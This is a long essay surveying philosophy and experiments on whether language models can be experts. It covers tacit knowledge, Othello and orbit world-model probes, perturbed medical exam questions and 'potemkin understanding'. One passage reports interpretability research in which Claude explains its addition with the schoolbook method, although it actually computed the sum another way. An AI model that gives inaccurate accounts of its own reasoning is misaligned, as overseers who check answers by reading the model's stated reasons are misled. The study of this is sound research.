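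Knowing who wrote a text can also help a reader decide how far to trust it. Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026) argues that knowing a human philosopher wrote a text gives readers some evidence that it deserves attention, because an expert's choice of words reflects sensitivities the expert may not be aware of. The argument assumes that human experts think better than language models. Someone who holds the truth-linked view would want that assumption tested in each field.

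The main reply to the novice's problem is that someone can be an expert without being recognisable as one. A brilliant physician in a town where nobody knows her is still an expert. It is also easier to check a model's reliability than a person's, because testers can put thousands of questions with known answers to the same model and publish the results, and few physicians would agree to such a test. But someone with expertise has to write the questions and mark the answers, and the results may not hold for the model's next version. A user can also learn from a high score only how often the model is right, not whether it is right in his case.

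A second opinion helps much only if it is independent. *Who Checks the Fact Checkers* argues against treating AI systems as superior intermediaries between science and the public, and prefers many human intermediaries who challenge one another. The example of the three advisers supports part of this argument, because if all three look up their answers in the same model, asking more than one adds nothing, however good the model is.

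## The view that expertise takes a community, a practice or understanding

A model that answered nearly every question about inherited diseases correctly would be an expert by Goldman's definition. Some philosophers and sociologists think it would still lack something. Some say an expert has to belong to a community of specialists, while others say that expertise is a skill people acquire only through practice, or that an expert has to understand the subject. A model could meet one of these requirements and fail another. For example, it might explain well why Fabry disease causes burning pain but be unable to tell which of this month's papers on the disease the specialists are ignoring.

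### Talking about physics and doing physics

The sociologist Harry Collins spent more than 30 years among physicists trying to detect gravitational waves, tiny ripples in space and time. He never worked as a physicist, but he learned to discuss the subject as they did. Collins calls this interactional expertise, a command of a field's language gained through long conversation with its specialists. Contributory expertise, by contrast, is the ability to do the work and add to the field. According to Physics World's *Spot the physicist*, Collins and his colleague Evans compare interactional expertise to fluency in a language and propose to test for it with an imitation game, much like Alan Turing's test for machines.

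In Collins's own test, an expert on gravitational waves set seven questions, Collins and a physicist from the field answered them, and a panel of gravitational-wave researchers compared the answers. *Faking it for physicists* (2006) reports that Collins fooled the panel. He concluded that outsiders such as science journalists can gain interactional expertise without formally studying a subject, but he did not claim to be able to do the physics. *Expertise revisited I* (2016) describes as futile his attempt to work out some principles of gravitational-wave data analysis for himself, which ended in a heated argument with the physicists.

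If this test is enough to establish interactional expertise, language models have a good claim to it, since short written questions with accepted answers suit them well. A newspaper column, reposted on a forum as *Faking It*, raised the question of whether Collins understood physics or only simulated understanding it. Anyone who thinks he understood it needs a reason to deny the same of a model that passes. They could reasonably ask for a harder test, because the judges compared only seven finished answers. A long conversation in which physicists could follow up on weak replies would be more informative about both Collins and a model.

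### How physicists decide what to ignore

Collins and Thorne (2026) argue in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* that models cannot decide what new work deserves attention, which every scientist has to do. Collins had earlier sent a few gravitational-wave physicists a paper that attacked the standard type of detector. Its author was a physics professor, and one of the recipients praised its clear text, equations and figures. The physicists still recognised it as fringe science and chose not to study it further.

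The physicists explained that they had never heard of the author or the journal, that the author had achieved little, that the journal's contributors mostly cited one another, and that attacks on relativity were out of date. Collins added that their training had taught them which journals to read. Collins and Thorne regard nearly all of this as tacit knowledge, which physicists acquire by talking to one another in small, closed groups. Models can't acquire it the same way, because physicists rarely write these conversations down and don't include models in them.

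An outsider could look up the author's record and the journal's citations, so these reasons support the argument less well than Collins and Thorne suggest. They accept that a model might reach similar verdicts from written sources, but reply that physicists also know when to make exceptions. For example, physicists gave a hearing to Joe Weber's claim that his type of detector was far more sensitive than anyone had believed. A model that judged ideas by how often people had written about them would reject everything new. But Collins and Thorne report no experiment in which a model had to judge the fringe paper or a promising new one, so they haven't shown that models judge ideas this way.

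Their example of the TEA laser, a high-voltage gas laser, is more convincing. Scientists who built one from the circuit diagram would naturally put the capacitor, a heavy component, on the bench, and the laser would not work. Scientists who had spent time with a successful group copied its habit of mounting the capacitor upside down above the laser. This shortened a wire, which was essential, but people only later understood why and wrote it down. A model trained on the early literature would have lacked this knowledge, however well it reasoned, but one trained on the later literature could have it. The example therefore shows that models are at a disadvantage where knowledge is new, not that they can never acquire such knowledge.

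Collins and Thorne also claim that many of the models' apparent gains in reasoning come from people writing down more solutions. They tested this in April 2025 with a variation on the Monty Hall problem. In the original problem, a contestant chooses one of three boxes, knowing that one contains a car and the others goats. The host opens another box to reveal a goat and lets the contestant switch to the remaining one. Switching raises the chance of winning the car from 1/3 to 2/3. Their version is set after an apocalypse. All 20 models they tried still advised switching, whereas all ten people whose answers they counted considered that a goat might now be worth more than a car.

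The contrast is striking, although Collins and Thorne left out four of the 14 human replies, two of them because they gave no explanation. But it gives little support to the argument about closed groups. Plenty of written text explains that goats give milk and cars need fuel, so the models did not fail for lack of access to private conversations. Collins and Thorne suggest a better explanation: the standard answer to a famous puzzle can lead models to overlook the details of a new version. They expect models to solve their puzzle once people have discussed it in print, so a later success would not show whether the models had learned to reason better or had learned the answer. Researchers would need new, unpublished puzzles to tell the difference.

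They do allow that machines could contribute to "hypernormal" sciences, such as molecular biology, where specialists agree so completely on methods that progress consists of solving set puzzles. Mathematics may also be hypernormal, since a proof has to follow fixed rules. If so, the new results that models have recently produced in mathematics would not refute the social argument.

### Skill that people cannot put into words

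The philosopher Michael Polanyi gave the classic account of tacit knowledge. As *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues, 2026) recounts, he began with the example that we can pick out a familiar face among a thousand but usually can't say how. Polanyi thought we do this by relying on many clues while attending to something else. Someone hammering a nail relies on the feeling of the handle in her palm but attends to the nail, and a pianist who starts attending to his fingers falters. Polanyi held that an art nobody can specify in detail has to pass from master to apprentice by example.

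The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an applied mathematician, described how a learner gets from rules to intuition in five stages. Learning to drive illustrates them:

1. A novice changes gear at the speed the instructor has named.
2. An advanced beginner also listens to the engine.
3. A competent driver has a plan, such as getting there quickly, which tells her what to pay attention to, and she feels responsible for how it turns out.
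4. A proficient driver senses that she is entering a wet bend too fast, and then decides whether to brake.
5. An expert eases off the accelerator without having to decide.

If the Dreyfus brothers are right, experts no longer follow the rules they learned as beginners, and a program made of such rules will not perform like an expert. This was a strong objection to the "expert systems" of the 1980s, whose programmers interviewed specialists and turned their answers into rules. It is weaker against language models, which learn from examples and whose developers cannot state what rules, if any, the models follow. Chuma and colleagues make a similar point about the line of programs from AlphaGo to AlphaProof, which proves theorems. The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon had replied to Polanyi that solving a problem takes only a way of generating candidates and a test for recognising a solution,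 with rules of thumb to guide the search. These programs do generate and test, but they guide their search with a learned estimate of which candidates are promising, which nobody can put into rules.

The emphasis on practice is the part of the argument from skill that still stands. The driver learned from the results of her own actions, whereas a model in the first stage of training learns from records of what other people did. Reinforcement learning can give a model something like practice in mathematics, where a computer checks its attempts, though the model may not feel responsible for them. It has not practised examining patients, so the argument counts more heavily against its expertise there than in mathematics.

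An inability to state rules does not by itself amount to tacit knowledge, because a stone cannot state any rules either. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, uses a more exact definition by the philosopher Martin Davies. Suppose a network completes ten differently worded sentences about the location of the Eiffel Tower with "Paris". If it has memorised each sentence separately, its behaviour merely fits the rule that the tower is in Paris. Davies would attribute tacit knowledge of the rule to it only if three conditions hold:

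- **Semantic description.** The inputs and outputs mean something.
- **Causal systematicity.** A single mechanism inside the network produces all ten answers. Altering that mechanism should change all ten and leave the Brandenburg Gate in Berlin.
- **Syntactic structure.** Inputs with the same meaning share an internal feature that sets this mechanism going.

Davies thought neural networks fail the condition of syntactic structure, because they represent the same word slightly differently in each context. For instance, "coffee" produces slightly different activity in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee". Budding replies that similar representations are enough if they lead to the same processing. Her main evidence is a 2022 study in which Meng and colleagues edited the weights of language models to change single facts, for example so that a model placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edits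 usually carried over to other wordings and left most unrelated facts unchanged.

Budding treats this evidence as preliminary. Some edits did not carry over, and others affected unrelated facts. Hase and colleagues later found that editing other parts of the network worked about as well, so Meng and colleagues may not have found where the network stores the fact. Davies's kind of tacit knowledge is also much more modest than Polanyi's. Anyone can say where the Eiffel Tower is, and a network's knowledge of the tower's location counts as tacit only because of how the network stores it. Budding's argument gives reason to think that networks can have tacit knowledge, but not that they have anything like an experienced physician's ability to recognize a sick child.

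### Learning from records of experts at work

Polanyi's apprentice learns by watching the master, and a model might do something similar with a written record. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, using conversations between mathematics tutors and children in the first five years of school. Each conversation ended with a child's mistake and was paired with a novice tutor's reply and the reply an expert would have given. In one, a child said that Mike had ten cookies left after eating three of his four. The novice praised the attempt and awarded a point. The expert suggested drawing four cookies and erasing the three that Mike ate.

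Cho and colleagues gave GPT-4o 320 of these conversations and asked it to write a guide to how the experts think. They compared this guide with a three-step guide that other researchers developed by interviewing four expert tutors. GPT-4o also wrote one guide without seeing any conversations, and another from the conversations but limited to three steps. Then 456 people who had never tutored mathematics each replied to five mistakes, with one of these guides or none. GPT-4o scored their replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness and caring.

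| Guide the novices received | Points by which they fell short of the experts |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o's guide, without conversations | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o's guide, from conversations, limited to three steps | 0.46 |
| Guide from interviews with experts | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o's guide, from conversations, no limit | −0.09 |

Novices with the unrestricted guide from the conversations did about as well as the experts, and clearly better than novices with the guide from the interviews. When GPT-4o wrote the replies, they scored 0.25 points higher with the guide from the conversations than with the one from the interviews. Newer Claude models gave broadly similar results, but Claude 3 Haiku, a weaker model from 2024, did no better with the guides it wrote than without them.

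The experts had evidently left something out when they explained their work, as Polanyi would have predicted. But the model's additions mostly concerned manner. Novices with its guide wrote more caring replies than those with the experts' guide, but not significantly more useful ones. About 60% of their replies opened with something like "Great job". GPT-4o's replies scored about as well overall with general teaching tips from two college websites as with its own guide, but 0.4 to 0.6 points lower on usefulness. This difference is the best evidence that the model had found something specific to teaching mathematics.

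A model assigned the scores, though they agreed fairly well with the ratings of eight experienced tutors (rank correlation of 0.71 overall and 0.54 for usefulness). Cho and colleagues did not measure whether children learned more from the replies. Their study therefore shows that a model can extract some unstated know-how from a record of experts at work when the record contains nearly everything the experts did.

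### If the closed group recorded its talk

If the gravitational-wave physicists recorded all their conversations and trained a model on the transcripts, Collins and Thorne could no longer object that the model had no access to the group's talk. They foresee this possibility and even imagine placing a model among the physicists to learn as Collins did, but they have two reservations.

One reservation is that scientific groups control who takes part in their discussions, whereas a model trained on speech from everywhere would learn from cranks as well as specialists. This is a good reason not to train on everything people say, but it does not apply to recordings of a single closed group. The other is that Collins himself, after 45 years among these physicists, still found something missing from his ability to make their judgements, because he had never served a general apprenticeship in physics.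 A model trained on the transcripts would at least have already learned from a great deal of written physics and practised on physics problems, though it would have no laboratory experience.

The transcripts would also leave out whatever nobody thought to mention. A group could pass on the habit of mounting a capacitor upside down without anyone knowing it mattered, so the habit might appear in a video but not in a transcript. New habits of this kind keep arising, so the physicists would have to go on recording.

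Even with complete recordings, the model would only overhear the group. Members correct one another and help decide what the field takes seriously, and a model could do this only if the physicists let it. If they excluded it, that would reflect its standing among physicists, not how well it judges papers. To test its judgment, researchers could train it on recordings up to a certain date and ask it which later papers deserve attention. They should compare its choices with the physicists' and also with the papers that later proved valuable, since a mere imitator would share the group's mistakes. One of the physicists Collins surveyed acknowledged the risk of such a mistake, missing "an unknown Einstein".

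### Understanding a subject and advancing it

In *On What It Takes to Be an Expert*, Croce imagines a ski instructor named Denny who memorises the answers to 10,000 questions so that his brother can cheat in a physiology exam. Denny has far more true beliefs about physiology than most people, but he is not an expert, because he doesn't understand any of them. For Croce, understanding a subject means grasping how its parts fit together and which of them matter. But Denny, like an encyclopedia, also fails Goldman's definition, because he can answer only the questions on his list. The remaining disagreement is over whether anything could answer new questions reliably without understanding the subject. Laboratory studies of how experts organise their knowledge and research on what models represent internally are relevant to this question.

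Croce also argues that an expert must be able to contribute to the progress of the field. Being able to help laypeople is not enough, because a grandmother with a vague idea of zoology can teach her grandson how fish breathe. It is also not necessary, because a reclusive chemist who makes discoveries is an expert even if she explains them badly. By this standard, answering patients' questions does not make a chatbot an expert. A model that proves new theorems is a stronger candidate, even if nobody can follow its proofs.

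Requiring experts to be able to advance their field seems too strict for many of the people we call experts. A family physician may recognise Fabry disease from a few clues but be unable to advance research on it. Croce sets practical skills aside and could say that diagnosis is one of them, but diagnosis depends heavily on knowledge. The ability to advance a field can also exist without understanding. A program that generated millions of formulas and kept those that a proof checker accepted might find a new theorem without understanding why it mattered.

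In *Experts or Authorities?* (2024), Ferrario, Facchini and Termine argue that expertise requires understanding and intellectual abilities that AI systems do not have. They reject accurate predictions as a reason to defer to such a system. But when a person successfully makes a system her own, they argue, the two can form a "hybrid" agent, which can be an expert. For instance, a physician might take a model's suggestion of Fabry disease, check it against what she knows of the patient and order an enzyme test. She and the model might be right more often together than either would be alone, and she could explain and defend the diagnosis.

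The argument is strongest against systems that only make predictions, such as a program that outputs a label for a scan and nothing else. A language model can also generate reasons for its answer and list findings that would change it. Those reasons may not be how the model reached its answer, but a critic can no longer simply object that the system gives no reasons, and must show that the reasons don't reflect understanding.

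It is also unclear who the expert is when a model produces a result that its user cannot explain. Chuma and colleagues report the mathematician Terence Tao's observation that people who obtain mathematical results by prompting a model often cannot answer questions about those results. Ferrario and colleagues could say that such a person has not made the system her own, so the two do not form an expert. But if the result is correct and important, either the model understood something that its user did not, or the field has advanced without an expert.

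## Whether expert answers rest on a model of the subject

A specialist who recognises Fabry disease usually also knows how it works. Patients lack an enzyme, so a fatty substance builds up in their nerves, kidneys and blood vessels. Knowing this lets her work out what to expect in a patient unlike any she has read about. A language model might name the disease just as reliably after learning only which words tend to occur together in case reports. It would then lack a world model, which is an internal representation that matches the structure of the subject and that the system uses to produce its answers.

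### Stochastic parrots and an octopus

The best-known argument that language models lack a model of the subjects they write about comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by the linguist Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues. The paper describes a language model as a system that stitches together pieces of text from its training data based on how likely they are to combine, without reference to what they mean.

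Bender and Alexander Koller had illustrated the idea a year earlier, in *Climbing towards NLU*, with a story about an octopus. Two English speakers live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it becomes so good at predicting the messages that it can cut the cable and reply in place of one of the islanders. It manages small talk well, and when the other islander describes a catapult she has built for coconuts, it can get by with vague praise. Then a bear attacks her, and she asks how to make a weapon out of sticks. The octopus cannot work out a useful answer because it has never connected the words "bear" and "stick" with the things they refer to.

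Bender and Koller use the story to argue that no system can learn what words mean from text alone. They also use it to predict that a system without a grasp of meaning will fail once a question differs enough from the text it learned from. The argument depends on one's theory of meaning, but researchers can test the prediction. Current chatbots give sensible advice about bears, but this doesn't disprove the prediction, because the web contains plenty of such advice and an octopus that had read it could repeat it.

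### How human experts see a subject

Human expertise also depends heavily on patterns. In *Perception in Chess* (1973), William Chase and Herbert Simon showed chess positions to a master, a good club player and a beginner for five seconds each and asked them to rebuild the positions from memory. When the position came from the middle of a real game and had about 25 pieces, the master placed about 16 correctly, the club player 8 and the beginner 4. When the pieces stood on random squares, all three placed only three or four correctly. The master's advantage therefore came from recognising familiar groups of pieces and remembering each group as a unit, rather than from a better memory in general. Three players are a small sample, but later studies confirmed the large advantage with real positions and also found a small one with random positions. Simon and Chase estimated that a master knows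 roughly 50,000 such patterns.

Experts differ from novices partly in which patterns they notice. Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981) asked eight doctoral students in physics and eight undergraduates who had just completed a mechanics course to sort 24 textbook problems. The undergraduates grouped the problems by the objects involved, such as springs or blocks on slopes, while the doctoral students grouped them by the principle that would solve them, such as conservation of energy, so a problem about a spring could go with one about a slope. The undergraduates could presumably state these principles after their course, but they did not yet see the problems in terms of them.

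Calling a language model a pattern matcher therefore does not by itself distinguish it from an expert. The model would differ from an expert if its patterns followed the wording of problems rather than how the subject works, much as the undergraduates grouped problems by springs and slopes. The sorting task would be a poor test of this, because a model could have learned the answers from textbooks, which often give the principle that solves a problem. Some researchers have instead trained networks on small artificial subjects, where they control everything the network receives.

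### A network that learned Othello from lists of moves

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) used the board game Othello, in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line, and the trapped discs change colour. Li and colleagues trained a network called Othello-GPT to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal moves. The network received each game as a list of squares, such as "F5 D6 C3", with no rules and no information about which squares are next to each other.

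After training, the move the network rated most probable broke the rules only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To check whether it had memorised the games, Li and colleagues trained another copy without the quarter of all possible games that begin with C5, one of the four possible opening moves. The copy still broke the rules only 0.02% of the time. Some positions in the withheld games were not new, because different openings can lead to the same position. However, the sequences of moves were new, and the network never receives positions.

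They then used probes to find out whether the network represented the board:

1. They ran the network on part of a game and recorded the activations at a given layer.
2. They paired these activations with the actual board at that point, on which each square was empty, black or white.
3. They trained a probe on 80% of the pairs to predict the state of each square from the activations.
4. They tested the probe on the other 20%, and compared it with a probe trained on a network with random weights.

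The best probe got about 1.7% of the squares wrong on the trained network, while the same kind of probe got about 26% wrong on the untrained network. A powerful probe might work out the board for itself from traces of the moves, but it would then have done well on both networks, because the untrained network's activations also contain those traces.

A simpler probe, which only adds up weighted activations, was wrong at least 20% of the time. Li and colleagues had labelled the discs black or white. When *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) instead labelled them by whether they belonged to the player about to move, simple probes worked well. A probe can therefore fail because its labels don't match the form in which the model represents the information.

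Li and colleagues also tested whether the network uses its representation of the board. To change a white disc on square E6 to black, for example, they adjusted the activations until the probe reported a black disc there. They repeated this at each later layer because the network otherwise partly restored the original board. They compared the network's predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board. In 1,000 positions from legal play, the network wrongly included or left out an average of 0.12 moves, compared with 2.68 when they left the activations unchanged. In another 1,000 positions that can never arise in legal play, the averages were 0.06 and 2.59. The network could not have learned correct moves for these impossible positions from its training games, so this is strong evidence that it uses an internal board to find legal moves. *Revisiting the Othello World Model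 Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) extended the experiment to seven language models, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, and concluded that all of them learned the layout of the board.

### A board made of local rules

These experiments do not show how the network works out the board. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 analysis by jylin04 and others, which found that an Othello network uses a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of narrow rules. One rule might turn over the disc on B4 when a player moves to A4 and already has a disc on C4. A person instead learns one general rule about trapped discs and applies it along every line. With enough narrow rules, a network can get almost the same results without representing the general one. Othello-GPT may therefore have a good model of the board but no compact model of how moves change it.

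Vafa and colleagues tested how much of the board such networks rely on when they learn something new. They trained their own Othello networks further on many small, invented tasks whose answers depended only on the board. A network that relies on the whole board should learn to tell different boards apart. On a scale where 1 is perfect, one of these networks scored 0.63 for pairs of boards with different legal moves, but only 0.46 for different boards with the same legal moves. When a network had to reconstruct the whole board, it often got some discs wrong but still produced a board with exactly the right legal moves. It had been trained only to produce legal moves, and had learned roughly as much about the board as that required.

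Even so, learning Othello helped with related tasks. When Vafa and colleagues trained a network to identify which player had more discs, it was right 96% of the time if it had first learned to predict moves, and 75% if it started from random weights. A network that had learned only lists of legal moves would probably not have benefited this much.

### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which made it possible to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law that also covers falling objects and tides. The force between two bodies depends on their masses and the distance between them:

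F = G × m₁m₂ / r²

Vafa and colleagues tested whether a network that can predict orbits has also learned Newton's law of gravitation. They trained a network on ten million simulated solar systems to predict where each planet would go next. Its predictions for new solar systems were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit. They then trained it further to predict the force on a planet. After training on 1% of the correct forces, it predicted the forces in our solar system poorly.

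They then trained it on forces from about 9,000 simulated systems and searched for the formula that best fitted its answers for new systems. They found a different formula in each of five samples. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not include the distance. The same search recovered Newton's law every time from the answers of a simple program that was given the true masses, positions and velocities.

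A planet's mass hardly affects its orbit, so no one could work out the force from the orbit alone. Vafa and colleagues therefore gave the network two correct forces for each test orbit, which left it to work out only how the force changes with distance. The strange formulas show that the network's answers do not follow Newton's law, but not that the network computes cosines of masses, because the search that produced them returns some formula for any set of numbers, however messy.

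Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 tokens, and the network began training with no information about which tokens stood for neighbouring places. When Liu and colleagues probed the trained network's representations of these tokens, they could recover the coordinates only roughly (R² of about 0.86). Without precise coordinates, a network cannot precisely calculate a planet's distance from the sun.

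They therefore trained new networks on ordinary numbers, and added some noise to the positions so that the networks learned to correct small errors. They also varied how many earlier positions each network could use. For short time steps, Newton's laws give the next position from only the last two:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

Two positions are enough to continue a planet's path in a straight line, but a network that sees only two has to calculate the pull of gravity to find out how the path bends. A network that sees 100 positions can fit an ellipse to them and follow it round. Probes found the quantities that each method needs:

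| Earlier positions the network could use | Fit of probes for force (R²) | Fit of probes for the shape of the ellipse (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

The networks that used more positions predicted orbits more accurately, so accurate prediction was not a sign of the deeper model. Both kinds of network had learned something true about orbits. But if a second star came close to the planet, its path would no longer fit an ellipse, though it would still follow the law of gravity.

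Liu and colleagues' study does not fully answer Vafa and colleagues. All its planets orbit stars of the same mass, so the force on a given planet depends only on its position. In the earlier study, the stars varied in mass. Liu and colleagues also relied on probes and did not alter the network's internal representation of the force to check that it affected the prediction. Their results show that this type of network can represent gravity, and that small decisions about its input affect whether it does.

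Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test on three language models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of five solar systems, each model received 450 positions of a planet, with the correct force for ten of them, and had to fill in the remaining forces. Most of the results were poor. These models can certainly state Newton's law, but the prompt didn't mention that the numbers were forces. The models may have failed to recognise them as forces, or recognised them and calculated badly. A physics student might also struggle with this prompt, but Vafa and colleagues did not test any students.

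### An unspoken diagnosis inside Claude

Results from small networks may not apply to models that learn from ordinary text, but researchers have used similar methods to study both. For example, they have tested whether language models make verbs agree with their subjects. After "The keys to the cabinet", a model should predict "are", even though the nearest noun is singular. Millière and Buckner describe models that made verbs agree with subjects many words away, even though they had learned only from text in which subjects and verbs were next to each other. When researchers erased the information about singular and plural from a model's activations, its verbs agreed with their subjects less often. The model had therefore learned something about sentence structure and was using it.

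The most detailed evidence for medicine comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), which also reports the experiment with "grab it" and "rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied Claude 3.5 Haiku by training a substitute for parts of the network, made of features that each respond to something recognisable, such as a disease. They traced how these features affected one another as the model produced an answer. Because the substitute might work differently from the original, they also suppressed features in the original network to see whether its answer changed as expected.

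The researchers described to the model a woman 30 weeks pregnant with pain under her right ribs, a headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly abnormal liver tests. They asked which one further symptom a doctor should ask about, and the model answered disturbed vision. Neither the prompt nor the answer mentioned preeclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy that can affect vision. But the symptoms had activated features for preeclampsia, and these features led to the answer. When the researchers suppressed them, the model suggested asking about loss of appetite, which fits a gallbladder problem.

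The model therefore reached its answer through a diagnosis, as a physician might. This would be hard to explain if it had only matched the prompt's wording to a likely next phrase. However, medical textbooks state that preeclampsia can disturb vision, so the experiment does not show that the model represents how the disease damages the body. Lindsey and colleagues also reported that their methods gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

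### Wrong explanations of right answers

The same researchers examined how Claude adds 36 and 59. One set of features estimated the sum at around 92. Another computed its last digit, 5, from the last digits 6 and 9. The model answered 95, the only number near 92 that ends in 5. But when the researchers asked how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in schools, which is to add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, and add the tens. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition from explanations people had written, but had to learn its own method for doing the sums.

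People also describe methods they have not used. Nisbett and Wilson reported in 1977 that shoppers asked to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings tended to pick the pair on the far right, but said they chose it for its quality. Experts can be wrong about their own thinking too. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008) gave strong chess players a position with a familiar way to win in five moves and a less familiar way to win in three. After finding the familiar solution, the players said they were looking for a shorter one, but their eye movements showed that they kept looking at the squares that mattered to the first. The expert tutors whom researchers interviewed about their teaching also left out part of what made their replies effective.

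A wrong explanation is poor evidence that a person or a model lacks skill in the subject. It is mainly a problem for people who check an answer by reading the reasons for it. A physician who reads a model's reasons for suspecting preeclampsia may be reading what people usually write about such cases, even if the model reached the diagnosis by a sound process. Steps that a model writes before it answers are somewhat different, because the model computes its answer partly from them.

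In Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence* (2026), the computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi describes an experiment in which he and his colleagues asked 50 people and six language models to rate the credibility of news sources and justify their ratings. The models often reached conclusions similar to the people's, but the people referred to facts, past events and experience, while the models' justifications reflected patterns in language. Quattrociocchi infers that models find correlations instead of judging as people do, and that they cannot represent truth at all.

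The experiment supports a more limited conclusion because it compares what people and models wrote about their reasons. Such accounts can be wrong, as Claude's account of its addition and the shoppers' explanations show. Researchers could test whether a model uses facts about a news source by telling it, for instance, that the source had recently retracted several stories and seeing whether its rating changed. They could also look inside the network, as Lindsey and colleagues did.

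### Medical questions without the expected answer

Changing a familiar question can test whether a model understands the subject without relying on what the model says about itself. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), Bedi and colleagues took multiple-choice questions in the style of medical licensing exams and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers". They kept the 68 questions for which a clinician confirmed that this was now the right answer. Someone who understands why the original answer was right should see that the remaining options are wrong.

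All six models did worse on the changed questions. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing before it answers, lost about 9 percentage points, while Llama 3.3 70B lost about 38. On 68 questions, that is 6 more mistakes for DeepSeek-R1 and 26 more for Llama. Llama's loss is large enough to suggest that many of its original answers depended on recognising the expected option. DeepSeek-R1's six additional mistakes are harder to interpret.

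Besides removing a familiar phrase, the change made the questions harder, because choosing "None of the other answers" requires confidently rejecting every other option instead of finding one that fits. Such an option is also rarely correct in real exams, so test takers who know the medicine could lose points if they tend to avoid it. Bedi and colleagues did not give the changed questions to physicians, so it's unclear how much of the loss is specific to models. Still, the finding fits well with the puzzle about goats and cars, in which models also gave the usual answer to a question whose details had changed.

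### Definitions that models cannot apply

People who can define a concept correctly can usually also use it. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue that exams work because people misunderstand a concept in only a few ways, and a small number of well-chosen questions can rule all of them out. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will both define and write it wrongly. If models misunderstand in ways that people do not, a model could pass the exam without understanding the concept. Mancoridis and colleagues call this "potemkin understanding", after the sham villages of Russian legend.

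They tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025 on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. For each correct definition, the researchers then asked the model to use the concept in three ways:

- When the models had to say whether an example fitted the concept, they were wrong about 28% of the time, where guessing would be wrong 50% of the time. The paper reports this as a rate of 0.55, on a scale where 1 is the result of guessing.
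- When they had to write an example that met certain conditions, they failed 40% of the time.
- When they had to change a text so that it did or did not fit the concept, they also failed 40% of the time.

In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme, but then completed a poem with a word that did not rhyme. When asked, it correctly answered that the word did not rhyme.

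These results clearly show that a correct definition of a concept from one of these models is weak evidence that the model can use it. They are less convincing evidence that models fail in ways people never do. Mancoridis and colleagues support that claim with examples of mistakes that a person who understood the concept would not make, but they did not give people the same tasks. The undergraduates in the physics study could probably define conservation of energy but still did not notice which problems it applied to. Some of the tasks were also a matter of judgement, such as recognising psychological biases in posts from an internet forum where people ask whether they are overreacting.

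Another test, which needs no human judges, checks whether a model is consistent with itself. Mancoridis and colleagues had models produce an example of a concept, or a deliberate non-example, and later asked the same model whether it fitted the concept. GPT-4o contradicted itself in about 32% of cases, compared with about 2% for DeepSeek-R1 and fewer than 2% for o3-mini. The two more consistent models both write out their reasoning before answering. But a model can have a stable and mistaken idea of a concept, as people often do. DeepSeek-R1 was only slightly better than the average model at recognising examples, and was one of the two worst at editing them.

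### Why a model can cover one part of a subject and not another

A network may represent one part of a subject well and another badly because its training didn't require the second. The Othello networks had to find legal moves, so they learned the differences between boards that affect legal moves better than the differences that don't. A network may also have an easier way to get the right answer, as the orbit networks did when they had access to 100 positions and could fit an ellipse.

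Millière and Buckner describe a sophisticated sceptic who accepts that language models interpolate well between familiar examples but denies that they reliably extrapolate beyond them. This view is more plausible than the claim that models only repeat what they have read, and it explains why small changes to a question can make a good model fail. But interpolation is easier for a network that represents the right features of its subject. The copy of Othello-GPT trained without a quarter of the games had never seen those lists of moves, but it could handle them because the board positions were not very different from those in the other games.

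The number of possible states affects how well a network models even a very simple subject. Vafa and colleagues trained networks on a walker that moves left or right along a line of squares. With two squares, the networks learned to treat different routes to the same square alike. As the line grew to five squares, they did so less consistently, although the next step they rated most probable was always legal. Medicine has far more states, so a model could answer the usual exam questions correctly and still represent only parts of the subject.

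A single score for "medicine" can hide large differences between a model's performance on common and rare cases. Its training data probably includes thousands of accounts of preeclampsia, but far fewer of patients with both Fabry disease and diabetes. Both diseases can cause burning feet and protein in the urine. Controlling the diabetes would not stop the Fabry disease from damaging the nerves and kidneys, because an enzyme deficiency causes that damage. A model that represents how the two diseases work could predict this without having been trained on such a case. A model that has learned only which symptoms go with which disease might predict that the burning will stop, even if it would correctly identify either disease in a patient who had only that one.

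## Whether training brings out expertise or puts it in

A base model may continue a patient's question with more questions, as a web page of frequently asked questions would, while the post-trained version gives a sensible answer. Either post-training brought out medical knowledge the base model already had, or it taught the model something new. If expertise is often latent, a low test score is weak evidence that a model would still do badly after a little more training.

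### Predicting the results of experiments

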